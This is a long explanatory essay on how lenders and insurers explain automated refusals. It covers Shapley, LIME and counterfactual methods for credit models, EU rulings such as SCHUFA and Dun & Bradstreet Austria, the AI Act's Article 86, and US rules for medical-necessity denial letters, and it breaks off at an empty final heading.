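Credit models contain many inputs that measure nearly the same thing, which causes two problems for Shapley values. Switching inputs one at a time can produce impossible combinations. Utilization is the card balance divided by the limit, so a file can't have a new balance with the same limit and the old utilization, and the model's output for such a file means little. Overlapping inputs also split the contribution of a single factor. If late payments explain 6 points of a gap but three inputs measure them, each input may get 2 points and rank below a factor that explains 3.

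Both papers therefore switch related inputs together as a group. One of Nair and colleagues' refused applicants had three late-payment measures that took 31.3%, 28.9% and 16.6% of the gap, while credit age took 26.5%. A letter with four reasons would have spent three of them on late payments. After the researchers combined ten inputs into five groups, late payments took 75.7% and credit age 30.2%. (The total exceeds 100% because other factors counted in the applicant's favour.)

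A lender can't get the group's share by adding up the shares it has already computed. For the same applicant, the two measures of debt had shares of 0.03 and −0.20 separately but −0.33 as a group, so the lender has to rerun the calculation with the groups in place.

Grouping also makes reasons vaguer. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a lender can't tell from a large share for revolving credit whether the letter should name a high balance, a low limit or high utilization. The lender has to choose among these some other way, and the choice matters to the applicant, who can pay down a balance but can only ask for a higher limit.

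### LIME and counterfactual search

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, approximates a complicated model with a simple one. It makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs them through the model, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. It then treats the factors with the largest coefficients as the most important.

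LIME measures how steeply the score changes near the refused applicant, whereas a Shapley value with an approved applicant as the baseline measures how much each factor contributes to the difference between the two applicants' scores. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for denials where the two applicants are far apart, because a linear formula fitted around the refused applicant may be unreliable for the approved one.

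Counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the file that would turn the refusal into an approval. For the man with 220 points, it might return 60 more points for utilization. But 20 more points for payment history and 40 more for utilization would also bring him to 280, as would many other combinations. Which change is smallest depends on how the lender weighs a missed payment against, say, a year of file age.

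Software typically puts features on a common scale according to how widely they vary in the training data, but that variation doesn't necessarily reflect how hard a feature is for the applicant to change. A rise in income that is modest on this scale might take years, while a large fall in credit utilization might take one transfer from savings. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan raised this difficulty, among others, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*.

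Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also noted that such advice assumes a decision with only two outcomes and a model in which increasing a favorable factor never hurts the applicant. Lenders often offer a range of interest rates, so someone who makes exactly the recommended change may get a loan on terms he can't afford. A borrower who reads "card balances too high" in a letter will also take that as advice.

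Nair and colleagues add that the lender estimates the boundary between approval and refusal from past data, so both its exact position and the smallest change that would turn a refusal into an approval are uncertain.

Some methods search only for changes a person can make. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026), which develops such a method for gradient-boosted models, found that this restriction reverses the field's usual ranking of methods.

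### Reasons that cannot change the outcome

Shapley values do not determine what would happen if the applicant changed one of the factors. In the earlier two-feature model, the approved applicant scores 10, the refused applicant scores 30 and the cut-off is 15. Utilization received a share of 12 and file age 8. A second model with no interaction, in which high utilization always adds 12 and a young file always adds 8, would produce the same shares and therefore the same letter. But lowering her utilization would bring the refused applicant's score down to 12 in the original model, which would get her the loan, and only to 18 in the second, where the lender would refuse her again.

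In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) cite an impossibility result by Bilodeau and co-authors showing that this weakness is general. Methods like SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, can give different scores to features that are equally able to change the prediction. Attribution methods also ignore whether a person can change a feature at all. Cheon and colleagues call the outcome "reasons without recourse" and consider it a practical danger because lenders typically pick their reasons with SHAP or LIME.

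Their alternative is to score each feature by the proportion of feasible changes to it that would produce an approval. In one of their examples, a model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works and scores 1. She can't change her age at will, so it scores 0. (This model breaks the assumption that more of a good thing never hurts. Someone told only to reduce her loans might pay off two of them and still be refused.)

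The same method applies to the man with 220 points. If his utilization points can rise from 60 to 140 in steps of ten, three of the eight possible improvements would bring his total to 280 or more, so utilization scores 3/8. Payment history and age of file both score 0.

Cheon and colleagues also examined real credit data. For one person denied credit by a gradient-boosted model, SHAP identified four features, including age and credit utilization. Changing any one of the four alone could not have led to approval. Only changing monthly income or having multiple credit lines could have done so, and SHAP listed neither feature.

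Responsiveness scores are limited to changes in one feature at a time, so payment history scores 0 for the man with 220 points, even though a perfect record plus 20 points of utilization would get him the card. They also give equal weight to every feasible change, whether it is easy or nearly impossible for the applicant.

The larger obstacle is legal. A lender that listed only responsive features might leave out the age of the man's file, which could well be a principal reason that Regulation B requires it to disclose. When nothing could change a prediction, Cheon and colleagues suggest that the lender could withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators. A US lender could not withhold it, because it owes reasons even to applicants who can't act on them. A responsiveness score would work better as an extra line in the letter, next to the principal reasons.

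### Testing explanation tools on credit models

Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested these tools for consumer lending in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. They knew of no other public, independent test of this kind at the time. They worked at Stanford with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation. Seven companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, applied their tools to the same four credit models, and the researchers added open-source tools. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The researchers trained them on a representative sample of real US credit files from 2009 to 2017. Four of the companies also supplied their own models.

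For each refused applicant, the tools listed the features behind the refusal. The researchers checked whether other people with similar values on those features were also likely to be refused. They also changed those features in the applicant's favour and tested whether the predicted risk fell more than when they changed randomly chosen features, or features closely correlated with the listed ones.

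Some tools passed both checks reliably, even on the complex models. Others did no better than picking features at random. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider on complex models. The accurate tools mostly produced the same reasons. When they differed, it was often because one listed 30-day late payments and another listed 60-day late payments. Most of those differences disappeared when the researchers grouped related features.

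These results are fairly encouraging for lenders that choose their tools carefully, but the test did not extend to the reasons given in denial letters. The credit bureau had masked some feature names, so nobody could turn the results into reason codes. The true reasons in real data were also unknown, so Blattner and Spiess could compare the tools with each other and with chance but could not establish that any tool had found the most important features.

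The verdict on a tool can also depend on the test. Shanklin and colleagues examined three standard measures of faithfulness:

- *Sufficiency* keeps only the named factors and checks whether the model still supports the same output.
- *Comprehensiveness* removes the named factors and checks how far that support falls.
- *Infidelity* checks how badly the attributed shares predict the change in the score when the inputs vary.

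They proved that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose an explanation names only one of two bad factors. If either factor alone triggers a penalty, the explanation does well on sufficiency, because the named factor is enough to bring the penalty, and badly on comprehensiveness, because the penalty remains when that factor is removed. If the two factors hurt only in combination, the same explanation does badly on sufficiency and well on comprehensiveness. Blattner and Spiess's two checks roughly correspond to these two measures, so a tool that passed both met a stricter standard than either check would set alone.

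US regulators have said little about how lenders should test their explanations. In an endnote to Circular 2022-03, the CFPB warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model. It said lenders must be able to validate those approximations, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". The circular did not specify a test, and the CFPB later withdrew it.

The warning applies more to LIME than to some other methods. Given a baseline, Nair and colleagues compute Shapley values exactly by running the model on all $2^n$ combinations of features, which they consider practical for up to about 20 features or groups. This leaves no approximation to validate, and the lender can also confirm that the shares add up to the gap. But as Sudjianto and Burakov observe, this shows only that the sums are right for the chosen comparison, not that the comparison was appropriate.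 A lender could fully satisfy the circular's endnote while using a baseline chosen to serve its own interests.

### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

One proposal is that lenders avoid the problem by using *inherently interpretable* models, which people can understand without further analysis. Scorecards are one example. Generalized additive models are more flexible: they can give each factor its own curve, but they add the curves together without interactions. Nair and colleagues show that each factor's share is then the difference between two points on its curve. The order of switching doesn't matter, there is no joint effect to split, and the lender reads the reasons directly from the model that made the decision.

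Using an additive model removes much of the difficulty. With additive models, credit history and utilization could not hurt an applicant only in combination, and two models could not have the same shares but different outcomes, as in the earlier examples. But if such interactions do predict default, an additive model will miss them and misjudge some applicants.

It is uncertain how much accuracy lenders would lose by using inherently interpretable models, and Blattner and Spiess did not assess the value of such models. Nair and colleagues provide partial evidence from simulated data on 50,000 card customers. They compared an unrestricted neural network with one whose predictions had to move in the expected direction as each of six factors changed. Given one customer who defaulted and one who didn't, the restricted network ranked the defaulter as riskier 79.7% of the time, compared with 78.7%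 for the unrestricted network. The restriction did not reduce accuracy in this test, but the restricted network still contained interactions, so it was not fully interpretable.

Traditional scorecards are also flawed because they usually sort a continuous quantity into bands. Someone who uses 29.9% of their credit limit may get many more points than someone who uses 30.1%. Nair and colleagues argue that when this difference determines whether an applicant is approved, there is "no way one can rationalize such a decision rule" to the applicant.

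Using an interpretable model also doesn't determine which comparison the lender should make. The three-factor scorecard has no interactions or hidden steps, and anyone can check its arithmetic. Yet utilization ranks first or last depending on whether the lender compares the man with a perfect applicant or a marginal one.

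## European rulings on credit scores used by another company

A lender that buys credit scores from another company may be unable to explain them because it never sees how they are calculated, and the scoring company can respond that it never refused anyone credit. US lenders must tell applicants the key factors behind a score. In the European Union, two judgments on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, address the scoring company's own obligations to the person it scored.

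Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. A company therefore has an obvious defence to claims under either article if a person acted between the model's output and the refusal.

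### Why the court treated a score as a decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after it received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but would not reveal the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts.

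In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the judges held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. They worked through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". The judges considered this broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay.
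2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. A computer produced the score, so this condition was easy to meet.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score was too low, the bank refused the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected OQ significantly.

The actions of the bank's employees affect only the third condition. The second concerns how SCHUFA calculated the score, and an underwriter's later review doesn't make that calculation less automated. The score would still fall under Article 22 if a bank employee read every file but nearly always followed the score. The CJEU's test is whether the bank "draws strongly" on it.

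The judges chose this reading partly to close a gap. If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal were the only decision, OQ could not demand the logic behind her score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no automated decision. She might be able to demand it from the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't have it.

The ruling did more than give OQ a right to information, because Article 22 prohibits automated decisions in principle, even if nobody complains. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. The only German law that might have met the second exception was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that it qualified, because it regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them. The CJEU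 left that question to the Wiesbaden court. If section 31 did not qualify, SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition every time it produced a score like OQ's.

The judgment's implications are less certain for a bank that runs its own model, as the bank in the car loan did. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, and its argument about the gap is much weaker when the same company calculates the score and refuses the loan. That company has access to the model's logic and cannot blame another company for the decision. It can still argue that its underwriter made the decision, which would take the refusal outside Article 22.

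### What the scoring company must explain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The assessment came from the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

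An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough, but Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to the Vienna administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check this information.

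The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) took a different approach. The judges held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result. The agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do this concisely and in plain language, and the complexity of the model is no excuse. (The CFPB's 2022 circular took the same view.)

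Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The judges derived this standard from the purpose of the right to an explanation. Article 22 lets people contest an automated decision and give their own point of view, and they can't do either without understanding why the decision went against them. A formula might let CK's expert reproduce the score exactly without helping CK work out what to argue.

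The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must be faithful to the method used. "Equal weighting" was short and easy to understand, but the Vienna court saw clear signs that what Dun & Bradstreet had told CK was untrue. The CJEU held that if the real assessment differed from the one CK received, the agency had to explain how it had reached the real one.

The judges wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. This permits a counterfactual explanation but does not require one. The judges did not specify which of the many possible changes an agency should choose, a familiar problem in counterfactual search.

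A counterfactual can be useful here even when it describes a change the person cannot make. Suppose the agency told CK that she would have passed if she were ten years older. She couldn't act on that, but she could object to it, which the GDPR is meant to let her do. It is harder to say what counts as a "different result". Dun & Bradstreet can calculate how another address would have changed the score, but whether the new score would have got CK the phone contract depends on the phone company's cut-off, which the agency may not know.

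The CJEU held that when a company claims the requested information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally excluded access when it would endanger a trade secret, because a national law can't fix the outcome of that weighing in advance.

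This seems a fair compromise, but it is slow for the person who wants the explanation. Few people would pursue a case over a €10 phone contract as far as CK did. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court first found in CK's favour, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

### When human review is only symbolic

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered human review inside a single company on 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. It issued three linked judgments in favour of drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs, according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023).

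Four of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes a process much like those used to deny credit. Software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's output.

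The lower court had accepted this description in 2021. According to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, Uber told the judges that a specialised team investigated each signal and that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. On that basis, the court found "meaningful human intervention" and dismissed the claim.

The appeal judges required more than a description of the procedure. For three of the four drivers, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. The messages closing the accounts had not specified what the drivers had done wrong. According to Fountain Court, the judges found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, and Uber had violated Article 22.

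The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him in person before closing his account. Uber's description of the interview was undisputed, and the judges found it plausible enough that a human had really intervened.

An interview is imperfect evidence that a person really reviewed a case, because a company could hold scripted interviews and ignore the answers, and an underwriter can read a payslip carefully without phoning the applicant. But the appeal judges were right to look at what happened to each driver, since Uber's written protocol was the same for all four. They also expected Uber to show that the review was real, which makes sense because the drivers couldn't see what the employees had done.

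The judges ordered Uber to tell the other three drivers about the logic of its automated decisions, including, according to the drivers' union ADCU, the factors it took into account and their weights. The interviewed driver, who had partly lost his case, did not get this explanation because the judges did not find that Uber had wrongly refused his request. Under these GDPR provisions, a real human review can therefore reduce what a company must disclose about the software that started the process.

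The Amsterdam judges were stricter about trade secrets than the CJEU later was. They read the GDPR's exception as applying only to the right to a copy of one's data, not to information about automated decisions. They added that Uber had not argued that refusing everything was proportionate. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company in Uber's position could ask a court or regulator to weigh its secrets, but it still could not withhold everything on its own authority. Uber did not comply with the order in time and, according to ADCU, had to pay €584,000 in penalties.

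In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for a different part of the same business. The fine concerned drivers whom Uber had suspended for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which cooperated on the case. The Dutch regulator found no human intervention at all, so it did not have to decide how heavily anyone had relied on the software. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the practices dated from 2018 to 2022. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber plans to appeal and maintains that its policies include human review.

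The fine does show that a temporary step can be a decision. A suspended driver earns nothing until a person reviews the case, and the review does not undo that harm. The same argument could apply to a lender that automatically freezes a customer's credit line and has an employee check the account the following week.

### How strongly a lender must rely on the score

The phrase "draws strongly" has been criticised as vague. A commentary on the website Mondaq asks what it means in practice and which features of a bank's behaviour would show it. It also describes the bank as the party engaged in automated decision-making. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, reads the judgment as placing the duty on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender". This reading fits the CJEU's wording better.

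The Wiesbaden court's finding that low scores led to refusal "in almost all cases" gives some guidance but does not settle what counts as a low score. Suppose the bank in the car loan example had bought its scores from an agency. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 score below 600, and the bank refuses them all. Another 300 fall in the middle band, where underwriters refuse 120. The other 500 score at least 680 and are approved automatically. If a low score means one below 600, the bank refuses 100% of applicants with low scores. If it means any score too low for automatic approval, the bank refuses 320 out of 500, or 64%.

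The car-loan applicant, who scored 641, is among the 120. On the first reading, the bank clearly draws strongly on the agency's scores, but not on her score. The CJEU did not say whether the test applies to a bank's practice as a whole or to each applicant.

The CJEU's looser standard is defensible because a precise threshold would be easy to evade. If the threshold were 95%, a bank could approve one low-scoring applicant in fifteen and otherwise ignore the files. The looser standard lets national courts examine how the bank actually makes decisions. This works well for the 200 people at the bottom, whose scores determine the outcome, but it does little for those in the middle band.

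High agreement between scores and decisions also doesn't prove that a lender relied on the scores. A careful underwriter might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because the missed payments that lowered the score also appear in the applicant's file. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish that underwriter from one who looks only at the score, so some measure of reliance on the model is needed.

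Another objection is that the agency may not know how its customers use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the bank's behaviour. An agency might send the same score for the same person to two banks, one of which refuses her because of it while the other hardly looks at it. The agency has then made an automated decision in the first case and perhaps not in the second, although it did the same thing both times.

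The agency sells scores for use in lending, and it can require its customers to tell it how they use them. It could also assume that every score is covered and explain it to anyone who asks. That would satisfy Article 15, but the agency would still need one of the three exceptions in Article 22 for every score it produced. There is also a risk that agencies will use contracts to forbid lenders to draw strongly on their scores, which would help the agencies in court without necessarily changing what the lenders do.

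Even an agency that complies fully can explain only its own part of the decision. The CJEU put the duty on SCHUFA because the bank generally doesn't know the logic of the score, but SCHUFA doesn't know the bank's cut-offs or what else was in the file. In the car loan example, an agency could explain the score of 641 but wouldn't know that the underwriter was worried about a payslip.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

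Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to covering the whole refusal, because it requires the *deployer* (the organisation using the AI system, here the bank) to explain both the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies when the deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

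Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. The bank would have to tell the car-loan applicant that her file went to an underwriter because of her score, and it would probably have to mention the unconfirmed salary as a main element of the refusal. Because the Act also lists AI systems used in employment as high-risk, someone like the interviewed Uber driver might get the explanation he didn't get under the GDPR.

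The Act lists the uses it covers in Annex III. In credit, these include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, but not systems for detecting financial fraud. In insurance, they include risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The insurance entry does not mention claims or medical necessity, so a private insurer's refusal to pay for more days in a nursing home would fall outside it. A separate entry covers public authorities, and those acting for them, when they assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare.

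Article 86 has three exceptions. It does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure, and it does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with it, restricts the right. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A bank might invoke this last exception by citing Article 15 of the GDPR. That argument should fail in a case like the car loan, because an agency's explanation of a score does not explain the bank's decision.

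It is unclear when people can start to use Article 86. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it shortly before that date. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendments postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and the related obligations, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The list of provisions with their own dates, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not include Article 86.

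Read literally, Article 86 already applies. But it gives rights only against users of high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a credit-scoring system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that applicants have no Article 86 rights against it until then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, but the bank's position looks stronger because the list has no effect until the classification rule applies.

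Some lenders may have even longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments also clarified a grace period for older systems. As the EU first adopted that provision, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. A bank that kept an old scoring model could therefore argue that it owed no explanation under Article 86 even after December 2027.

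## What a letter denying medical care must explain

US law gives patients a right to reasons when a private insurer stops paying for a nursing home, a decision the EU's AI Act does not apply to. The details depend on who provides the coverage. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private employers' health plans. Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits, follow separate federal rules.

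### The claims rule for employer plans

Section 2560.503-1 of title 29, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Claims procedure*, lists what an employer health plan must put in a denial letter. Besides explaining how to appeal, the letter must contain:

- the specific reasons for the denial
- the plan provisions behind it
- any further information the patient needs to supply, and why
- any internal guideline the plan relied on, or an offer of a free copy
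- for a denial based on medical necessity, an explanation of the clinical judgment that applies the plan's terms to the patient's circumstances, or an offer to send one free

The letter only has to offer the last two items, so a patient may have to write back before she learns how anyone applied the plan to her.

The patient has at least 180 days to appeal. The person who decides the appeal can't be the person who denied the claim or that person's subordinate, and can't defer to the first decision. If the denial involved medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a health professional with suitable training who took no part in the denial. The plan must also identify any medical expert whose advice it obtained, even if it ignored the advice.

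These safeguards are designed for earlier opinions that came from people. A model is probably not a "medical expert", so the plan need not identify it. The ban on deference covers the first denial but does not mention a forecast or score that preceded it, so the second reviewer could start from the same number as the first.

### D.K. v. United Behavioral Health

The claims rule leaves open how much a letter must explain. The leading decision is *D. K. v. United Behavioral Health* (2023), from the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver. The reviewers in the case were human, and the court's reasoning did not concern models.

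A.K. was a middle-school-age girl with severe depression who had attempted suicide many times. Between March 2012 and November 2013 she went to psychiatric emergency rooms at least ten times and spent more than 235 days in residential treatment, as well as long periods in hospitals and day programmes. When she improved under 24-hour care, United would cite the improvement and end coverage. She would then move to a day programme and soon harm herself again.

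Her parents asked United to cover twelve months of residential treatment, and her clinicians wrote letters in support. United's outside reviewer approved three months. In February 2014 the parents asked for more time, and five denials followed.

| Denial | Reason given | What the reviewer did not address |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | The plan excluded out-of-network residential treatment | The plan had no such exclusion, and the reviewer thought she appeared to need long-term residential care |
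| Second | The same exclusion | Her parents had already pointed out the mistake |
| Third | Not medically necessary: her diagnoses had not changed and she had not harmed herself for three months | Whether she would be safe outside the 24-hour facility where she had spent those months |
| Fourth | Not medically necessary: she had met the goals of her admission | What weight her clinicians' opinions had received, which her parents had specifically asked |
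| Fifth (external reviewer) | She had improved, and a therapeutic school with outpatient support would have been enough | Her clinicians' reasons for recommending a long stay |

The third letter, the first to consider medical necessity, came ten months after the request.

The judges accepted the Supreme Court's 2003 holding that an insurer need not defer to a patient's own doctors. But if the patient submits a medical opinion that contradicts the insurer's conclusion, the insurer must respond to it. The judges also faulted the letters for citing nothing in A.K.'s medical records. The few facts about her in the letters could have supported either outcome. An unchanged diagnosis, for instance, might mean that she still needed treatment.

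United argued that its reviewers' internal notes showed they had considered the clinicians' opinions. The judges refused to count the notes because A.K.'s parents had never received them. Failing to engage with a doctor's opinion is a ground for appeal, so a family needs to know whether the insurer engaged with it. An insurer that reveals its reasoning only in court also deprives the family of an earlier chance to answer it. The plan also promised specific reasons in writing.

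A.K. died while the case was on appeal. The Tenth Circuit upheld an order that United pay for the treatment and did not give the company another chance to review the claim.

By the same reasoning, an insurer could not make up for a poor letter by producing a model's log in court. But the judges asked whether the letters responded to the family's evidence, not what led the reviewer to refuse. A medical director could sign a denial because a predicted discharge date had arrived, then have someone write a careful reply to the patient's doctors. That letter might satisfy *D. K.* but would arguably lack the "specific reason" that the claims rule requires.

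The judges thought health insurers must explain why they disagree with a claimant's doctors, although the rules expressly require this for disability benefits and not for health benefits. They added that even if simple health claims required less, A.K.'s would still require that explanation, for reasons that included its complexity and the "human review of claims". An insurer that automates its denials might cite this passage to argue that it owes less explanation when software makes the decision. That result would be perverse, and the main holding doesn't support the argument.

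### Courts that followed the decision and one that did not

In August 2023, the Tenth Circuit again applied its requirement of a "meaningful dialogue" between insurer and patient. Bloomberg Law's *United Healthcare Must Reassess Residential Treatment Denials* (2023) reports that the insurer had given a teenager's family inconsistent reasons. This time the family won only a new review. That December, the same court ruled that another refusal to cover a teenager's residential care was arbitrary, according to Health Law Weekly's *Tenth Circuit Says United Improperly Denied Coverage of Teen's Residential Treatment* (2023).

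In September 2024, the Fifth Circuit extended the approach to another part of the country in *Dwyer v. United Healthcare Insurance Company*. United had stopped covering a girl's treatment for an eating disorder and won at trial, but the appeal judges reversed and ruled for her father. They wrote that phrases in the letter such as "you are better" had "no medical significance", and called for a "particularized evaluation" of her needs. Reed Smith's *Why 2024 was no better than 2023* (2025), a law firm's review of the year, objects that accreditation standards limit how difficult the language in these letters can be. The standards do restrict vocabulary, but an insurer can still explain in simple words why it disagrees with a doctor.

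In January 2026, two appeals courts reached different results within a week. In the Sixth Circuit case, *T. E. v. Anthem Blue Cross Blue Shield*, Anthem had covered a 13-year-old boy's residential treatment for three weeks. The judges held that Anthem "shut its eyes" to his clinicians' opinions and read his records selectively, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthem Ordered to Rethink Child's Mental Health Coverage Denial* (2026). They ordered Anthem to reconsider.

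Five days later, in *R. R. v. California Physicians' Service* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld Blue Shield of California's refusal to cover another boy's residential treatment. Two of the three judges held that an insurer does not violate ERISA merely by failing to answer letters from the patient's doctors. They also let Blue Shield cite evidence in court that its denial letters had not mentioned. They reasoned that an insurer may not switch to a new rationale during a lawsuit but may bring new evidence for its original one, and that Blue Shield had always said the stay was not medically necessary.

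Judge Paez dissented. Blue Shield had repeatedly suggested treating the boy in a less closely monitored setting, such as a partial hospitalisation programme. His family had already shown that one such programme had discharged him on his third day because it could not accommodate him, and Blue Shield never acknowledged this.

The dissent is more convincing. If "not medically necessary" counts as a complete rationale, an insurer can hold back almost everything a patient would need for an appeal and still use it in court. The majority did note that the new evidence was already in the record and available to both sides, so an insurer would find it harder to introduce a forecast that the patient had never seen. The decision is also unpublished, which means it does not bind later panels, and the majority did not mention *D. K.*

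### Whether a patient can obtain the model's output

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a patient in an employer plan can request free copies of everything "relevant" to her claim, in addition to the letter. This includes anything "submitted, considered, or generated in the course of making the benefit determination", whether or not the plan relied on it. It also includes records showing that the plan followed its own safeguards for consistent decisions, and any policy statements about the treatment for her diagnosis.

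On a plain reading, most model outputs about a particular patient qualify. Suppose a model estimates that a request has a 62% chance of meeting medical necessity, and software therefore sends the request to a nurse. The plan generated that figure while deciding the claim, so the patient should be able to get it even if the nurse never saw it.

The closest official support is a letter from the U.S. Department of Labor (2021) about a recorded phone call. An insurer had refused to give a claimant the recording, saying that it made recordings for quality assurance and did not rely on them to decide claims. The Department replied that it did not matter whether the insurer had relied on the recording if it had generated the recording while making the decision. The quality-assurance purpose favoured disclosure, because such records can show whether a plan followed its safeguards. An insurer that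 called its model a workflow tool and kept the scores out of the claim file would be making much the same argument.

The nursing-home forecast is a harder case. The insurer produced it when the patient arrived, before anyone considered ending his coverage, and could say it was for discharge planning. The patient could answer that the forecast set the date of the review that ended his coverage. He would find it even harder to obtain the model's weights or training data, which existed before his claim. A cut-off might count as an internal rule that the plan must disclose, but only if the plan relied on it for the denial. If the cut-off only determines which requests software approves automatically, the plan can say it based the denial on a doctor's later judgment.

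No court or Labor Department guidance appears to have settled whether the definition covers a model's output. KFF noted in May 2026 that no guidance or regulation had yet explained how ERISA's "full and fair" review applies to AI tools. It also described a Labor Department case against a claims administrator that had allegedly denied claims automatically in bulk, without assessing each one. That case might have clarified the law, but it settled. In the lawsuit over nH Predict, patients are seeking information through ordinary civil discovery. The order in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026) rejected the company's objection to producing documents from before July 2019.

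Even a broad right to documents helps only patients who ask for them. Patient advocates testified that getting documents from a plan often takes longer than researching and writing the appeal, according to the ERISA Advisory Council's *Group Health Plan Claims and Appeals* (2024). The council, which advises the Labor Secretary, recommended that the Labor Department require plans to disclose whether they used AI to make a benefit determination. The recommendation, which is not binding, was partly a response to reports of batch denials, including those at Cigna.

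### Medicare Advantage notices

When a Medicare Advantage plan refuses care, it must send the patient a written notice with specific reasons in understandable language. Since January 2026, under rule 0057-F of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a plan that denies prior authorization for anything other than a drug must also give a specific reason to the doctor or hospital that made the request, whether it replies by fax, phone or web portal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that the rule also cut the standard deadline for a decision from 14 days to seven and requires insurers to publish their rates of approval, denial and approval after appeal.

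A nursing-home patient whose coverage is ending gets a different notice, which need not explain why it is ending. The Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage must give the date coverage ends and instructions for appealing to an independent reviewer. The patient must normally receive it at least two days before that date and can request a fast appeal until noon on the day before coverage ends. For the man with the broken hip, whose coverage stopped on day 17, the deadlines were day 15 for the notice and noon on day 16 for the appeal.

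The insurer must send a detailed explanation only after he appeals. The explanation must cover why the insurer considers the care no longer necessary, the Medicare rule and any insurer policy or rationale behind the decision, and the facts about him that make them apply. In the invented case, the insurer's letter already contained the medical finding, which the first notice doesn't have to include. On request, he can also see whatever the insurer sent to the independent reviewer, but this will include the 16-day forecast only if the insurer sent it.

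### Three ways to write the same denial

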